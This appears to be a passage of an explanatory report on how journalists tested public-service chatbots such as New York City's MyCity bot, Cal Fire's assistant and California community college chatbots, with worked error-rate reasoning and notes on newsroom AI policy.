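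Southampton and Newcastle universities are leaving Turnitin anyway and cited the planned terms, according to Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (2026). Westminster is leaving too, but it gave other reasons, including that plagiarism checking is "largely ineffective" against AI-written work. A Turnitin spokesperson told Luckhurst that the company trains the classifier that identifies AI writing but does not train a generative model. Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, admitted that the company had communicated the changes poorly but said that some universities short of money were using them as an excuse, according to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026).

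Cal State instructors were still using Turnitin's detector in spring 2026, even as the university system paid for ChatGPT for everyone on campus, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*. San José State University's *Turnitin Clarity* describes another Turnitin product the university tried that semester, which lets instructors see a paper's drafting history. With it, a student accused of using AI would have drafts to show, as Hahn's student did, without needing to save them.

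## Reporters' own tests of chatbots

The Markup's reporters tested public chatbots by asking the kind of questions users would ask, then comparing the answers with the law or official information. Chatbots that answer questions about rules and public services are easier to check than AI-writing detectors, because the right answer is usually on record, while it is hard to find out who really wrote a text. Reporters also need to ask an LLM-based chatbot the same question several times, because most of these chatbots choose among the likelier next words partly at random, so their answers can vary.

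### New York City's chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams launched the city's chatbot on 16 October 2023 as a pilot on MyCity Business, a new website for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised owners "trusted information" on complying with regulations and avoiding fines. It also acknowledged that AI can produce inaccurate results.

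On 29 March 2024, The Markup published its findings jointly with two local newsrooms, Documented and The City. According to The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), the chatbot got several basic questions wrong:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
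| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law passed in 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No | Rules on notice do exist |

Similar errors appeared in other languages. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot and found more. The chatbot's answers included a claim that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant, but lockouts are illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days.

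The reporters didn't find a business that had broken the law because of the chatbot, and said it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on its answers. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for restaurants and bars, had welcomed the new website in the city's launch announcement, but he also said that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen some himself.

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, responded that the pilot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". That could be true even if every error in the story was real. A chatbot that answered 10,000 questions with 95 percent accuracy, for example, would give 9,500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones. Brown gave no figures for calculating the chatbot's actual accuracy rate.

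### Repeating the voucher question

The chatbot once gave a Markup reporter the right answer about housing vouchers, but when ten staff members then asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. The wrong answer was therefore very unlikely to be a rare mistake.

Let p be the chatbot's error rate on this question. If the answers are independent, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row is p¹⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the lowest error rate that fits the result reasonably well:

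p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Because all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot's error rate on the voucher question was at least 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would give ten wrong answers in a row in about one in a thousand such tests. Counting the earlier right answer as an eleventh trial lowers the bound to about 64 percent, but the reporters had also received wrong answers before the ten-person test and didn't say how many.

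Asking again is also a poor safeguard when the error rate is this high. Even at 74 percent, a landlord who asked twice would get two wrong answers more than half the time.

The calculation depends on the answers being independent. If the system had stored its first answer and reused it, the ten replies would count as only one. The result also covers only one question at one time, so it can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong about tips or cash, let alone about the more routine questions that may have made up most of its traffic. The news site Quartz later asked the chatbot about rental assistance and got the right answer, perhaps by chance or because the city had already made changes.

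### The mayor's defence and the new disclaimers

Adams said at a press conference on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that Adams admitted some answers were wrong but said technology is developed by finding problems in public. Adams's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to early MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time.

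The comparison with MapQuest is weak, because a driver who follows bad directions soon notices, while an employer who wrongly keeps tips may not find out until someone complains. In the meantime the workers lose the money, though they never used the chatbot. Public testing does uncover questions that developers wouldn't think of, but the city could have found many of these errors by having lawyers from its own agencies try the chatbot before launch.

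The city also changed the warnings on the chatbot's page. The original page described the chatbot as trained to provide official business information, and a small note said the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had none. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that, after the story, the city labelled the chatbot "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The new warning undercut the chatbot's purpose, since whether a business may refuse cash is a legal question. The chatbot still said yes when the reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

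The Associated Press ran its own test on 3 April and got more wrong answers. One was that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and another was that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it told customers. Because the AP used its own questions, these errors are good evidence that the problem went beyond The Markup's examples.

The chatbot may already have been changing by then. The Markup twice asked it a question that a tenant lawyer had posted online, about withholding rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs. Both answers differed sharply from the one he had received, and one included a disclaimer the reporters hadn't seen before, that the system was not a lawyer. Outside tests like this can go out of date within days, because operators can change their systems as soon as they read the story.

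### Removal

The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. But in December 2025, the New York City Comptroller concluded in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. The audit covered the whole MyCity project, on which the city had spent $100 million.

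On 28 January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced his decision to remove the chatbot at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap over two fiscal years. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but the cost of running it was unclear. If Mamdani meant the cost of building it, removing it would not recover the money. Either way, half a million dollars is about 0.004 percent of the budget gap, and Mamdani said that removing the chatbot would not close the gap.

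The reporting contributed directly to the decision to shut down the chatbot. Mamdani's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said a member of his transition team had seen the stories by The Markup and The City and suggested to him that cutting the chatbot could save money. On 4 February, The Markup reported that the city had taken it down. A notice on its page said the beta test had ended. The reporting had led to warnings within days, but the city removed the chatbot only 22 months after the first story, under a new mayor who needed cuts.

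New York still uses AI to answer residents' questions. In *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, Donnelly (2026) describes typing "sewer backup" into the AI search of the city's app for complaints and service requests and not getting the right answer. This is only one search, but the city's oversight of AI has had gaps too. Smart Cities Dive reported that the state comptroller, following up on a 2023 audit, found that the city's technology office had not finished procedures for monitoring the accuracy and bias of AI tools.

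### Cal Fire's chatbot

The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (Cal Fire) has a chatbot that generates answers from two of the agency's websites. Citibot, which sells chatbots to local governments, built it. CalMatters tested it in 2025, and The Markup reported that none of its answers was incorrect but that some were out of date. Asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, the chatbot gave a six-day-old figure of 50 percent, from 10 June. The fire was by then 85 percent contained.

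Separating outdated answers from incorrect ones makes the chatbot look somewhat better than it should. When asked about jobs at Cal Fire, it answered that there were none, but the state's website listed two. That answer would have misled someone looking for work whether it was outdated or incorrect. The answer about the fire at least included a date, so readers had a chance to notice it was old.

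The reporters also varied the wording of their questions. Only "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies. When they asked about a "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit", the chatbot gave a link or said it wasn't sure, although two of those terms appear on the website it draws on. Rewording tests whether users need to know the right phrase. In the New York test, staff instead asked one question repeatedly, which shows how much the answers vary by chance. Ideally a test would do both, because a single answer to each version can't show whether the wording or chance made the difference.

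The chatbot couldn't provide evacuation orders for particular fires. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes gave no answer. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to answer questions about evacuations. He said about four staff members had tried likely questions before the launch, the agency was reviewing real queries to improve the answers, and the public should be patient.

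Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said agencies should set performance criteria before they choose a vendor, ideally with benchmarks from an independent party. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, recommended having members of the public try the system before launch. Such a trial would probably have exposed the evacuation kit problem, since people outside the agency are more likely to use different names for the kit.

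### Community college chatbots

In March 2026 The Markup and CalMatters published tests of chatbots at California community colleges. Some were question-library chatbots, which answer from a list of questions and answers that staff maintain. They can fail when an entry is missing or out of date. A generative chatbot can attempt almost any question, but it can produce a fluent false answer when no entry exists.

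East Los Angeles College had a chatbot that answered from a question library. It handled common questions well, but The Markup found that it named a former president as the current one and gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. When asked in Spanish whether students need a Social Security number to enrol, it directed students to the registrar's office to update their number, and when asked the same question in English, it gave an answer about financial aid. According to Betsy Regalado, an associate vice chancellor, staff review the library at least once or twice a year, so an answer can stay wrong for months after a change.

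Fresno City College's chatbot, which comes from the same provider, Gravyty, had similar problems. Reanna Carlson, a student there, found that it gave accurate information about free food on campus only when her question contained a typo. The reporters repeated the test and got the same result.

Santa Monica College had replaced its own question library with a chatbot that uses ChatGPT and draws on the college's website. It answered most of the reporters' questions successfully. At first it did not mention the campus wellness center when asked about mental health counselling, but the college has since corrected this.

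The faults in Los Angeles came from a system that looks up prepared answers, so they are not evidence against generative chatbots, though the story's title, *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*, could leave readers thinking that generative AI caused them. Santa Monica's better results are only weak evidence in favour of generative chatbots. It is one college, and its staff regularly update the website, so its chatbot may have done better partly because it had better information.

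Opinion on which chatbot design is safer seems to have shifted. After the New York story, Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that his city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use LLMs. Two years later, the city's community college district planned to replace its question library with generative AI. Curation works only if staff keep the entries current, which is harder across nine colleges. A generative chatbot reduces that work but still needs accurate web pages.

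### Cost and round-the-clock service

Officials in both states praised the chatbots' convenience. Shortly before The Markup's first story, Kevin Kim, New York's small business commissioner, said the chatbot served people 24 hours a day without putting them on hold. He also said government must not lose people's trust "even one time". Esau Tovar, Santa Monica's dean of enrollment services, said constant access helps international students who are abroad and that having staff answer the same questions would cost much more.

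The figures support Tovar's argument better at his own college than elsewhere. Santa Monica pays $57,000 a year for about 4,000 conversations a month, or roughly $1.20 each. The district that includes Fresno pays nearly $870,000 over three years and reports about 5,000 interactions a month, or about $4.80 each, though its contract also covers live chat and text messages. If an employee costs $40 an hour and spends six minutes on each question, each question costs $4, so Fresno's chatbot would not clearly be cheaper than staff during office hours. It would still be cheaper at night, when an employee might wait a long time between questions.

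Regalado said her district would keep supporting its chatbot as long as students used it heavily. But use is a poor measure of success, because a student who gets a useless answer and tries again raises the total. Bryan Hartanto, an Indonesian student at Santa Monica, found the newer chatbot a useful starting point but would still ask a person about anything that could affect his visa.

### Why these tests don't give an error rate

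The reporters chose the questions in all of these tests, which is a sensible way to look for serious failures. A single confirmed chatbot answer that employers may take tips is enough to justify a warning. But the published stories don't give the total number of questions or the share answered wrongly, and that share would depend on how many difficult questions the reporters included. The Markup's ethics policy sets a goal of publishing the data behind its stories whenever possible, and a full log of questions and answers would have helped readers judge these tests.

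Outside testers also can't tell why an answer is wrong. A generative chatbot may retrieve the wrong page, retrieve an outdated one, or misstate a correct one. Each problem needs a different fix, but identifying which one occurred requires the operator's records.

Larger tests in 2026 came closer to measuring error rates, but they covered general-purpose chatbots. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district 48 percent of the time. Because the Post chose addresses by a fixed rule, it could not favour places where it expected errors. The 48 percent figure isn't the share of voters affected, because counties vary enormously in population.

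In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter. Error rates ranged from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. Their makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disputed parts of the findings. Chatbots still made consequential mistakes about official rules in late 2026, but the average is a poor guide to any one product, and none of these rates applies to a city's or college's own chatbot.

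### ChatGPT as a reporting assistant

The Markup's journalists have also tested whether a chatbot could help with their work. In early 2024 Jon Keegan, an investigative data journalist there, used ChatGPT as if he were covering the February 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. He had not reported on the accident, but he could check the answers against the federal incident report.

Keegan described the results in an article republished by Nieman Lab. He asked for a map of the crash site, and ChatGPT placed the marker far from any railway tracks. When he asked for the source of the coordinates, it cited only "general knowledge", although he had uploaded the incident report earlier in the conversation. It marked the right place after he pointed it to the document. He also needed several attempts to get a correct table of the hazardous chemicals released. ChatGPT saved him time decoding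 railcar numbers, and he found it most useful for writing and correcting computer code.

Keegan's main objection was that ChatGPT could not show the exact basis for its claims, which a reporter needs before publishing a fact. Code is easier to check because a journalist can read it and run it to see whether it works. His trial was one person's experience with an early 2024 product, so it doesn't show what later models can do. Reporters can still usefully distinguish between output they can check quickly and output that takes as long to check as to research.

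In August 2023 Sisi Wei, then The Markup's editor in chief, said staff could not enter unpublished drafts into ChatGPT, because the newsroom would lose control over how the text was used. According to Digiday's *How publishers like The Marshall Project and The Markup are testing*, she did enter published headlines to see whether ChatGPT could improve them, and found all its suggestions worse than the originals.

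Around the time of Keegan's trial, The Markup added a section on AI to its ethics policy. As of January 2026, The Markup does not publish stories written by AI or use AI to make its artwork. It may print AI-generated text or images when they are the subject of a story, but must label them. Journalists must clearly disclose any use of AI in published work and apply the newsroom's usual data standards to the results. The policy also commits the newsroom to assessing the privacy and security of AI tools before using them, though it doesn't repeat Wei's ban on entering drafts.

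The rules allow the use of AI in research. The Markup and CalMatters have used Facebook's AI model to help count the money the company makes after violent news events. In April 2026 Neil Chase, the chief executive of CalMatters, told CapRadio that the organization was using its own non-generative AI tools to search data about the state legislature for possible stories.
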